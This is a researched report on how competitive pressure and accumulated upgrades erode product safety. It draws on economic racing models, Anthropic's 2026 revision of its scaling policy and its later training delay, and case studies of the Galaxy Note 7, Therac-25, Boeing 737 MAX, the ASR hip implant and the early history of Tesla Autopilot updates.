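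A maker can release a more dangerous robot without deciding to accept the extra danger. Its engineers may have fixed everything they found, and after eight weeks without trouble the robot looks much the same to them as it would have after 20. If each of five upgrades brings one such hazard, 20-week tests leave an average of 0.7 hazards in the final product, and eight-week tests leave 2.2.

Longer testing also has limits. Another eight weeks after the first 20 would raise the chance of finding the hazard by only seven percentage points, and some makers would be right to release by then. The formula doesn't help with a hazard that the test cannot reveal, such as a fall downstairs when the laboratory has no stairs.

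### When safety pays

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, asked why companies in other industries don't all race to the bottom on safety, since a drug company, for example, also gains by reaching the market early. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, liability and customers make safety failures expensive enough to keep safety at a level most people accept. They also doubted that being first is always worth much, because a company that enters later can learn from the leader's research and knows more about what customers want and regulators allow.

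These protections work best when buyers can tell which product is safe. Askell and colleagues compare complex AI systems with aviation software, whose safety passengers can't evaluate. A family choosing between two robots has a similar problem, because they can read on the box how much the arm can lift but not how long the maker tested it.

Companies also have less incentive to prevent harm to people who are not their customers. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as the cars' owners. Bengio and colleagues add that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is delayed, spread over many people or hard to trace. Harm from a long series of upgrades could easily meet all three conditions, because no single release caused it.

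Where these incentives fail, rival companies may still be able to cooperate. Askell and colleagues argue that cooperation is more likely when companies trust each other, gain a lot if everyone is careful, lose a lot if nobody is, lose little if they are careful while rivals cheat, and gain little by cheating themselves. For example, two robot makers could agree on the same maximum force for an arm and still compete on price and battery life. The argument is conceptual, however, and includes no estimate of how often these conditions hold.

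More recent models show that restraint can sometimes arise without an agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that care only about profit and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would end both firms' profits.

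The firms have to weigh growth against survival. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. If the firms are level with each other and with safety knowledge, and the risk ahead is constant, both earn more by slowing together to the pace of safety than by racing together when the risk exceeds (1 − g)(α − β), where g is the pace of safety as a fraction of the firms' top speed. For example, if racing together would raise each firm's profits by 10% a year, and safety advances at 60% of top speed, both do better by slowing together when the risk of disaster is above 4% a year.

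But each firm still has to expect the other to slow down. Fudenberg and Koh found that only racing is stable when risk is low, only slowing down is stable when risk is high, and either can be stable in between. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) presents a related model in which firms would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop.

Fudenberg and Koh also disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about the effect of information. In their model, firms find it harder to hold back when each can hide its progress for a while, because a firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead before its rival reacts. The two results are compatible because the teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can respond to news about a close rival only by gambling. Firms that meet repeatedly can also use such news to check that the other is keeping to a slower pace.

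The assumption that a disaster would hit every competitor fits advanced AI better than household goods. One maker's exploding phone does not end the profits of every phone maker. But a serious accident with one brand of home robot could frighten people away from all brands, which would give the makers a common interest in caution even if they disliked each other.

Several models examine industry structure and possible government responses. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, finds that splitting an industry among more firms moves a fixed pool of resources towards speed, which agrees with the usual result in the 2013 model. In *Both eyes open* (2023), unsafe development becomes less profitable when regulators detect it more often. Financial support is less reliable, as *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) identifies cases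 in which cheaper computing power leads developers to make safer systems, but finds that a subsidy to a developer who is only somewhat more careful than its rivals can often do harm.

All these results depend heavily on numbers that nobody has measured. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). The paper assumes that governments can choose only between a complete pause and a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. Governments that believed the risk was 1% might well choose differently.

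### What happens under real deadlines and real competition

It is hard to tell whether competition makes consumer products more dangerous. Makers rarely publish how long they tested a product, and a recall can be a sign of a careless maker or of a careful one that reported a fault quickly, so much of the useful evidence comes from related fields.

Drugs approved just before a regulatory deadline seem more likely to have safety problems later. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the US regulator approved in the last two months before its review deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds that a drug was later withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high for the deadline group, and the odds that it later received the strongest type of warning were 4.4 times as high. The first figure is very uncertain (95% confidence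 interval 1.3 to 27.8) because few drugs are ever withdrawn, and officials at the regulator disputed the data. The study also examined a regulator's deadline rather than competition between makers.

Hill and Stein (2025) came closer to measuring a race in *Race to the Bottom*, a study of biologists who work out the structures of proteins. The field has objective measures of how good each published structure is. The most promising proteins attracted more competing teams, who finished the structures sooner but at lower quality. The pattern was weaker among scientists whose jobs depended less on publishing first, which suggests that the race was part of the cause. The finding may not carry over to consumer products, because a poor protein structure doesn't injure its users and scientists have no customers to lose.

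Customers do not always push for safety either. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more local competitors were more likely to pass a car, and more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Drivers wanted their cars to pass, and the people breathing the exhaust had no say. By the same logic, competition should protect a robot's owner more than it protects the neighbours.

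Competition may speed up the repair of a faulty product as well as its release. In *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (2010), Arora, Forman and colleagues found that software companies repaired a security flaw sooner when their competitors had the same flaw.

An experiment on racing produced mostly null results on the questions it was designed to answer. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people in a game where they chose between safe and unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved the player 1.5 steps and gave a larger immediate reward, but added to the risk of a setback if the player won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The researchers had predicted that people would be more careful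 when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but they found no difference. A player's general willingness to take risks also did not predict unsafe choices.

Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 players. When an opponent had just made an unsafe choice, a player's odds of doing the same were roughly 80 to 90% higher. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, so the paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Because every player had a competitor, the experiment cannot show what people would have done without one, but it does suggest that carelessness can spread between competitors.

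### The Samsung Galaxy Note 7

The best-known story of a product rushed out to beat a rival is probably that of Samsung's Galaxy Note 7, a large smartphone. It went on sale on 19 August 2016, four weeks before Apple's iPhone 7. Its battery held 3,500 milliampere-hours, about 17% more than the previous model's, the Note 5. The increase looked ordinary, because another Samsung phone released that spring already had a slightly larger battery.

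Within days, some of the phones caught fire. On 2 September, with 35 cases reported, Samsung stopped sales and offered to replace about 2.5 million phones. It had bought batteries from two suppliers and believed only one supplier's were faulty, so it used the other's in the replacements. Then some of the replacements overheated too. On 5 October, one filled a plane's cabin with smoke before take-off in Louisville, Kentucky. Samsung ended production on 11 October, and two days later the US regulator widened its recall to cover the replacements, bringing the total in that country to about 1.9 million phones.

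In January 2017 Samsung and three outside firms published the causes of the Galaxy Note 7 fires, after tests on about 200,000 phones and 30,000 batteries. In the first supplier's batteries, the casing left too little room at one corner, which bent an electrode and could cause a short circuit. In the second supplier's batteries, faulty welding had left sharp points that could pierce the layer between the electrodes, and some batteries lacked insulating tape. Samsung accepted responsibility for setting the battery's specifications and for failing to find the problems before launch.

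The 35 early cases were about one for every 70,000 of the 2.5 million phones made. By the rule of three, a laboratory would have had to run roughly 200,000 phones for as long as customers did to be 95% sure of seeing at least one fire, and that is about the number Samsung tested afterwards. The true rate among phones in use was higher, because many of the phones were still in shops, but ordinary testing could still have missed the fault. A few more weeks of running complete phones might not have helped much, but X-raying the batteries or taking some apart might have. Samsung added both checks after the recall.

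It is less clear whether Samsung rushed the Note 7. In September 2016 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that managers had expected a dull new iPhone, brought the Note 7 forward to take advantage, and pressed suppliers to meet tighter deadlines. Samsung replied that it launches a phone only when development is complete. The technical investigations explained the battery faults but not how Samsung had set its schedule. The launch dates don't settle the question either, because Samsung unveiled the Note 7 eleven days earlier in the year than the Note 5 but put it on sale at almost the same point in August.

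The case that Samsung hurried the replacement is stronger. It chose the remedy within days, before anybody had established the full cause, and then offered millions of people a phone with a different defect. But by then Samsung was under pressure from phones burning in people's homes as well as from Apple, and waiting would also have been dangerous.

Investigators can sometimes obtain internal documents that settle whether competition led a maker to release an upgrade too early. They did so after Boeing upgraded an old airliner to compete with Airbus. A former safety engineer's lawsuit against the robot maker Figure AI may produce similar documents about home robots.

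### Anthropic's dropped promise

Companies rarely announce that they are weakening a safety commitment because of their competitors, but Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, did so on 24 February 2026. Its 2023 policy committed it to pause developing and releasing its models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before they reached certain levels of capability. The new version contains no such general commitment.

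Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for. An executive told TIME that one-sided commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead," a remark Semafor repeated.

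In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its models had come close to some of the capability levels in the old policy, but the company could not tell whether they had crossed those levels. In biology, for instance, the models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. Longer laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies ended. Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic had hoped, and the company thought that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible to achieve alone.

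Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and some conditional promises. It will delay a highly capable model as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or if all competitors that will soon have one have strong safety measures that Anthropic does not yet match. If only one competitor adopts a better precaution at a reasonable cost, Anthropic promises to try seriously to match it, but not necessarily to delay its model. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments about competitors. The company also began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

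An obvious weakness of the collective-action argument is that any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals can make it, and most probably do. If they all act on it, nobody slows down, and each can sincerely blame the others. The 2013 teams are in a very similar trap.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They argue that if the problem really is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation. They also point out that the company still sets its own safety goals and judges its own progress.

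Yet Williams and Freund ended up more favourable than they began. The old promise was weaker than many had thought, because a footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. The promise also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, since the admission could trigger a costly pause. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it would not keep.

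By the summer, many people in the industry wanted someone else to solve the collective problem. Fortune (2026) reported in July that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if necessary. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus that slowing down alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. Fudenberg and Koh note the opposing worry that government intervention would mainly protect the companies already ahead.

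On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would unilaterally delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and make the model's behaviour more reliable. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei called the delay substantial, because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said that no particular incident had prompted it. The company may extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

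Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with Anthropic in recent months. In November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters. They wanted a ban on using AI models to build more capable successors. Amodei proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model could help develop the next one, and said Anthropic would try a 14-day version itself.

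Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not expect a six-week delay to ruin the company, which counts against the idea that any delay is commercially disastrous. But they were also reacting to Amodei's call in the same essay for mandatory testing and limits on the training of powerful models, which would slow Anthropic's competitors as well.

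## What happened when new machines were approved on the strength of old ones?

Investigators have reconstructed in detail how a radiotherapy machine, an airliner and an artificial hip harmed people after regulators approved them largely because they resembled earlier products. Professionals operated or fitted all three, and each could do far more damage than a household gadget such as a floor robot. These cases are still the best evidence about accumulated change, because courts, legislatures and safety agencies could demand the makers' internal documents, and hospitals and airlines keep records that households don't. But the cases are famous because they went wrong, which limits what anyone can infer from them.

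### The Therac-25 and its missing interlocks

The Therac-25 treated cancer with radiation. Hospitals in the US and Canada installed eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government files.

In the 1970s Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) and a French company, CGR, added minicomputers to two French machines that already worked without them, and called the results the Therac-6 and the Therac-20. The computer was only a convenience, and both machines kept their interlocks, the circuits and mechanical parts that physically prevent a dangerous action. AECL then designed the Therac-25 around the computer, relying on software for much of the patient protection and leaving out some of the interlocks. One programmer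 wrote the software over several years, starting from Therac-6 code and borrowing routines from the Therac-20.

The machine treated shallow tumours with a weak beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the skin. For deeper tumours, it fired a beam with about 100 times the current at a target to make X-rays, and a filter then absorbed much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each treatment. The main danger was that the strong beam would come on without the target and filter in front of it.

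A fast typist could make the software move the turntable to the electron position while keeping the beam settings for X-rays. This happened if an operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back, changed the letter to "e" for electrons and finished within eight seconds. Operators often made this slip because most treatments used X-rays. They could correct it quickly because of a small upgrade. After operators complained that entering a treatment took too long, AECL had let them copy values by pressing the return key.

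The Therac-20 had the same software fault as the Therac-25 but had hurt nobody. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that fuses blew and breakers tripped up to three times a week when a new class started, and then not again for months. Beginners' unusual corrections at the keyboard triggered the fault, but the protective circuits stopped the beam from turning on. The Therac-20's safety record therefore depended on its software and interlocks together, but AECL reused the software in the Therac-25 without the interlocks. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained Therac-20 routines until after the accidents.

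AECL carried out a safety analysis in March 1983, but it seems to have covered only hardware failures. The company assumed that testing had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining ones out of the analysis. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion and gave no justification for the number. The quality assurance manager later told users that the software had been through 2,700 hours of use. By the rule of three, even 2,700 hours without an accident would be consistent with one accident every 900 hours.

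The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required only that AECL submit a notification showing that the machine was "substantially equivalent" in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market.

### Ten months to find the fault

The first known overdose burned a woman in Marietta, Georgia, on 3 June 1985. She told the technician straight away that she had been burned, and the technician replied that this was impossible. When the hospital's physicist asked AECL whether the machine could deliver an unspread beam, the company's engineers said it could not.

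In July, a machine in Hamilton, Ontario, stopped and displayed a message that it had delivered no dose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, as operators routinely did, and kept trying until the machine shut down after five attempts. AECL could not reproduce the failure. It suspected a faulty switch on the turntable, changed the design, and told hospitals that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer.

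That number delayed the discovery of the real fault. When a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn in December, the staff even X-rayed her heating pad to see whether its wires matched the stripes. Their physicist later wrote that they had not suspected the machine because of the improvement AECL had claimed. In February 1986 AECL told the hospital that the Therac-25 could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases, although the Marietta patient had sued the company three months earlier.

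In the spring of 1986, two men in Tyler, Texas, received overdoses three weeks apart, and both died. The same operator had made the same correction each time. After the second accident, the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked with the operator until they could produce the error at will. AECL's engineers could not reproduce it until Hager explained that they had to type quickly.

AECL reported the Tyler accidents to the FDA on 15 April 1986. It had taken a little over ten months from the Marietta accident to recognize the hazard, and the machine overdosed four more patients in that time. AECL had acknowledged a hazard as early as the summer of 1985 but had misidentified it.

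The machine was still dangerous after the typing fault was found. In January 1987 another patient in Yakima received an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 rads (a unit of radiation dose) instead of 86. This time the software skipped a check of the turntable's position because a counter had rolled over to zero, as it did on every 256th pass. The patient, who already had terminal cancer, died in April from complications related to the overdose. An AECL manager said that changes the company had designed after the Tyler accidents, but not yet installed, would have prevented this one. In February 1987, 20 months after the Marietta accident, the US and Canadian regulators had AECL tell hospitals to stop using the machine for routine treatment. AECL then added interlocks that did not depend on the software.

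There is little evidence that competition contributed to the accidents. AECL and CGR cited competitive pressures when they ended their partnership in 1981, and the Therac-25 was more compact and economical than its predecessor. Leveson and Turner write that companies generally drop interlocks because they consider them not worth the expense or because they trust software more, but they could not get detailed information about AECL's management. They describe no document that shows AECL hurrying to beat a rival. They also warn against blaming the accidents on any single cause. AECL had no system for following up reports of injuries, and if it had, it might have found the fault in 1985, even without interlocks.

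### The Boeing 737 MAX and the rule for changed products

Competition had a clearer influence on the Boeing 737 MAX. In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 airliner with more fuel-efficient engines. Boeing had been considering an entirely new aircraft, but in July 2011 American Airlines, a major Boeing customer, agreed to buy 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks Boeing committed to putting new engines on the 737 instead.

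The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the 737 in 1967 and approved the MAX in March 2017 as the twelfth derivative of that design. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, the maker of a derivative must show that the parts it changed, and the parts those changes affect, meet the applicable safety standards, but it does not have to reassess the rest. Some of the standards that applied to the MAX dated from 1967.

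Airlines also wanted their 737 pilots to be able to fly the MAX without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots needed the training. This gave Boeing a strong reason to present every change as small.

One such change was software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The new engines were larger and sat further forward, which tended to lift the nose when the wing met the air at a steep angle (a high angle of attack). MCAS countered this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for steep turns at high speed. It activated only when the angle of attack was high and the turn produced a strong force, and it could move the stabiliser by only 0.6 degrees.

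During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably when close to stalling at low speed, so it extended MCAS to cover that. The stabiliser has to move further at low speed to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A slow aircraft also does not produce the strong turning force that MCAS had required, so Boeing removed that condition. MCAS now depended on the angle of attack alone, which it read from one sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two.

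### What the review of the 737 MAX missed

After two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to examine how it had approved the plane's flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule. It also found that the process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effects.

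The angle-of-attack sensors are the clearest example. They were the same as on the previous model, the 737 NG, and none of the changes affected them, so they fell outside the review. But their readings affected MCAS. A false reading on the older model could confuse the pilots with false warnings, while on the MAX it could also make MCAS push the nose towards the ground. The panel recommended that reviewers look at "areas affecting a change" as well as the areas a change affects.

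The panel also found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after Revision C, a version that worked only at high speed. Boeing added the low-speed function in Revision D, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Boeing saw no need to repeat the analysis because it had decided that high speed was the critical case. Its engineers did not regard MCAS as new, partly because a military tanker already had a system of the same name.

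A separate Boeing analysis covered the case in which one angle-of-attack sensor stopped working while the other gave false readings. Boeing already rated this combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it added MCAS. It therefore never worked out what would happen if one sensor gave false readings while the other worked, a much more likely failure that apparently set off both fatal crashes.

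Boeing relied on pilots to correct any MCAS error and assumed they would do so within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees per second, the stabiliser would move about 1.1 degrees in that time, which Boeing thought pilots could overcome. The original version of MCAS would have reached its limit of 0.6 degrees in just over two seconds and stopped. The later version could keep moving the stabiliser for more than nine seconds, so a pilot who took ten seconds to respond would face four times as much movement as with the original. It could also start again after the pilot had corrected it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times, and cited research in which airline pilots took substantially longer even when they expected a problem.

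The FAA was poorly placed to notice any of this. It had delegated much of the checking to about 1,500 people inside Boeing, supervised by an FAA office of 45. Information about MCAS reached the FAA in fragments, through separate documents and groups. During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA officials who decided on training were not fully aware of it. The panel believed that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

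The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who carried out checks on the FAA's behalf. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure report based on an 18-month investigation by the committee's Democratic staff, names production pressures, flawed design criteria and faulty assumptions about pilots as causes. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) reports that the committee also listed a culture of concealment among the main factors.

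Competition explains why Boeing modified an old aircraft and wanted pilots to need little new training, but it explains less well why Boeing relied on one sensor. The aircraft already had a second sensor, and comparing the two would have cost little next to the price of a new airliner. Boeing's engineers seem to have left the comparison out mainly because they did not think a false activation was very dangerous.

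### Two crashes in five months

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air 737 MAX with a wrongly calibrated sensor repeatedly pitched down on a flight to Jakarta. The crew switched off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser and landed safely. The next day, a different crew flew the same aircraft. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

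The FAA reacted quickly but did not ground the aircraft. On 7 November it ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots on what to do if the stabiliser moved by itself. In December its analysts estimated that, without a correction, the fleet would have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA judged that the new instructions would keep the risk acceptable while Boeing prepared a software fix. On 10 March 2019, before the fix was ready, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after take-off, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later.

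If the order of 7 November counts as acknowledgement, the recognition lag was only ten days. The FAA took another four months to ground the aircraft, and the Ethiopian crash happened in that time. Reviewers missed the hazard before release, and a regulator then recognised but underestimated it, so the MAX is a poor example of a hazard that nobody noticed once the product was in use.

### What changed in aviation

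FAA (2021) lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor first among the safety issues it reviewed before the MAX returned to service, followed by the system's repeated commands. The corrected MCAS compares both sensors and acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and pilots can overpower it with the control column. Pilots must also train for such failures in a simulator, a requirement Boeing had tried hard to avoid.

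Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Act required manufacturers to tell the FAA about safety-critical systems and any changes to them, tightened the FAA's control over company employees who check aircraft on its behalf, and told the agency to re-examine with foreign authorities how it approves new versions of existing aircraft. In August 2024, the FAA updated its general rules for assessing the safety of aircraft systems. The Joint Authorities Technical Review had asked it to speed up this update because the recommendations behind it dated from 2001.

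The panel's most ambitious proposal was to reverse the starting assumption, so that reviewers would treat the whole aircraft, including its crew, as affected by a change until the maker showed otherwise. The panel also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety features and has to be replaced. For a robot maker, the equivalent would be a rule that the sixth version needs a full assessment unless the company proves that the fifth version's assessment still applies.

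### The ASR hip and its 95 ancestors

An artificial hip consists of a ball fixed to the thigh bone and a cup in the pelvis. In most designs the ball is metal and the cup has a plastic lining. In the ASR XL, made by DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, both surfaces were metal. As they rubbed together they shed metal particles, which could damage the surrounding tissue.

The FDA cleared the device in July 2008 without requiring a clinical trial. The clearance was based on a 510(k), the same kind of notification used for the Therac-25, which is named after a section of the law. In a 510(k), the maker shows that the new device is substantially equivalent to one or more earlier devices, called predicates. Those predicates may have been cleared the same way, in a chain going back to devices already on sale when the law took effect in 1976. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k)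 process* explains, in a review of earlier criticism, that equivalence supports only the conclusion that a device adds no new safety hazards and works at least as well as its predicate. If the predicate is unsafe, the new device may be unsafe in the same way.

In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ASR XL's predicates, and their predicates in turn, and found 95 devices spanning more than five decades. Many predicates in the system had never been assessed for safety and effectiveness. Even a device that its maker has recalled can serve as a predicate, unless the FDA formally removed it from the market or a court ruled against it. By one estimate, about 4.3% of devices cite a recalled predicate.

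About 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed a revision, an operation to replace the implant, within five years, more than four times the average for artificial hips. The revision rate also grew with time. In *The 10-year outcomes of the ASR XL Acetabular System*, Jin, Ran and colleagues (2019) followed 74 Chinese patients with ASR implants for an average of just over seven years, and surgeons had to revise 18 of the hips, or 24%. With so few patients, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 35%.

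A long chain of equivalence can hide change in the same way as a moving baseline. For example, RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals, reported on a study in *The Lancet* which found that metal-on-metal hips failed at a 2% higher rate for each extra millimetre in the ball's diameter. Enlarging the ball by two millimetres raises the failure rate by about 4%, which is too little for anyone to notice quickly. Going from 28 to 52 millimetres raises it by about 60% (1.02²⁴ ≈ 1.61). *Femoral diameter and stem type are independent risk factors for ARMD* reports that surgeons at one hospital performed 1,036 ASR operations between 2004 and 2009, and used a ball wider than 50 millimetres in 554.

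The chain also creates interaction hazards by allowing combinations that nobody has tested. A maker can cite several predicates for one device, such as one for the shape of the cup and another for the metal surface, even if no earlier hip implant had both.

### Why the hip escaped a stricter check

US law already had a stricter approval route for high-risk devices, which required evidence of safety and effectiveness. Metal-on-metal hips belonged in that category, but types on sale before 1976 could keep using the easier route until the FDA wrote new rules for them. According to RAPS, Congress told the FDA in 1990 to draw up a schedule for finishing this work, and in December 2012 the agency still had not done so. The FDA began requiring the stricter evidence for metal-on-metal hips in 2016, six years after DePuy's worldwide recall.

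Australia's national register of joint replacements had flagged the ASR's unusually high revision rate by 2008. DePuy withdrew the device there in 2009 and recalled it worldwide in August 2010. The delay was therefore one to two years, depending on the country. It could easily have been longer without the register, because a surgeon who sees a few failed hips a year cannot tell whether the implant is at fault.

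Plastic linings wore out faster in younger, more active patients, and makers responded with a wave of new designs, some of which revived metal-on-metal surfaces that surgeons had abandoned decades earlier. There is little direct evidence that the makers were racing each other, but the rules gave each of them a reason not to run a trial. A company that spent years on one would reach the market long after a rival that claimed equivalence. Rita Redberg, a cardiologist who co-wrote the ancestry study, told UCSF (2013) that many patients, and even doctors, did not know how many devices were on sale without clinical data.

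The FDA also clears most medical devices that contain AI by the 510(k) route, though it now has separate rules for updating them.

### How much can disasters prove?

These cases, like the accidents that investigators blame on drift, became famous because they ended badly, so they are weak evidence about how often upgrades go wrong. Engineers routinely reuse designs, often because long experience has shown them to be safe.

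The safety record of airliners is reassuring. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review reported in 2019, the world was averaging one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights, and one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline in over ten years. Many of those aircraft were derivatives of earlier models, including the 737 NG, which had a very good record over two decades, and the A320neo, which had no pair of crashes in its first years comparable to those of the 737 MAX.

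Bad luck doesn't explain the MAX's two fatal crashes, because both involved the same software acting on the same kind of false reading. The crash count alone is weaker evidence. The MAX had made roughly half a million flights when the FAA grounded it, and at the worldwide average, the chance of two or more fatal crashes in that many flights is between 1% and 2%. That made the MAX stand out, but with dozens of airliner models in service, one might have such a run by chance.

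Hip implants as a group have also done better than the ASR. Of 2,118 hip devices the FDA approved between 1976 and 2020, 246 (11.6%) were later recalled, but only 34 (1.6%) because of their design. Ordinary metal-on-plastic hips, which mostly reached the market by the same route as the ASR, can last ten years in more than 95% of patients.

Counting devices understates the harm, though, because a single bad design can reach many patients. More than half a million Americans received metal-on-metal hip implants, according to RAPS. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger, since makers recall some devices over minor problems and leave other poor ones on sale.

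These figures also don't show whether an upgraded product is more dangerous than a new one. New designs have hazards too. Boeing's 787, which was not a derivative, was grounded for three months in 2013 after its batteries overheated. A fair test would compare derivatives with new designs of the same age and use, which overall crash and recall rates cannot do.

A better way around the selection problem is to compare each failed product with close relatives that weren't chosen because they failed. The Therac-20 ran the same faulty routine as the Therac-25 but still had its interlocks, so the fault blew fuses instead of killing patients. The 737 NG had the same angle-of-attack sensors as the MAX but no MCAS. The ASR did much worse than the average hip implant in the same registers. These comparisons are good evidence that a part or design can be safe in one product and dangerous in the next,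 even when the two are equivalent on paper. The evidence is strongest for the Therac-25, where the software fault was identical, and weakest for the ASR, which differed from other hip implants in several ways at once.

The products counted as safe in such a comparison may include some that injured people without anyone realizing the product was the cause. For months, the burns in Marietta and Yakima would have counted as unexplained injuries rather than Therac-25 accidents. Leveson and Turner cite a US government study that found the FDA learned of fewer than 1% of deaths, serious injuries and equipment malfunctions in hospitals. Hospitals at least have physicists who can measure a dose and doctors who examine the patient afterwards, whereas a family whose robot knocks over a grandparent may blame a loose rug.

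## What happened when cars and chatbots were upgraded while people were using them?

AECL, Boeing and DePuy sold new models, and a regulator looked at each one, if only briefly, before anybody used it. The carmaker Tesla, the driverless-taxi company Waymo and OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, have instead changed products people were already using. US law does not require a carmaker to get federal approval before sending out an update, and OpenAI did not need outside approval to release a new version of ChatGPT in 2025.

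All three companies later had to repair or withdraw something. The problems went unrecognized for about three days with ChatGPT, about three months with Waymo and more than seven years with Tesla's Autopilot.

### Ten years of new abilities at Tesla

Autopilot controls a Tesla's speed and keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD), which costs extra, also handles turns, traffic lights and city streets. Despite the names, both require a driver who watches the road and is ready to take over at any moment. Tesla delivered most of the features below by remote update, and many owners received them in cars that could do less when they bought them.

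| Date | Change | Check on the driver |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Car steers itself within a lane | Senses force on the steering wheel |
| September 2016 | Radar becomes a main sensor for obstacles | Locks out drivers who repeatedly ignore warnings, until they park |
| October 2018 | Car suggests lane changes and takes highway exits | Steering wheel, with more frequent warnings |
| April 2019 | Car can change lanes without asking the driver to confirm | Steering wheel |
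| October 2020 | A few owners test FSD on city streets | Steering wheel |
| May 2021 | New Model 3 and Model Y cars have no radar | A camera in the cabin starts to watch the driver |
| November 2022 | Any North American buyer can use the FSD test version | Steering wheel and camera |
| 2024 | AI trained on driving video takes over most of FSD's decisions | Camera largely replaces the steering-wheel check |
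| June 2025 | Teslas carry paying passengers in Austin, Texas | A Tesla employee rides along |
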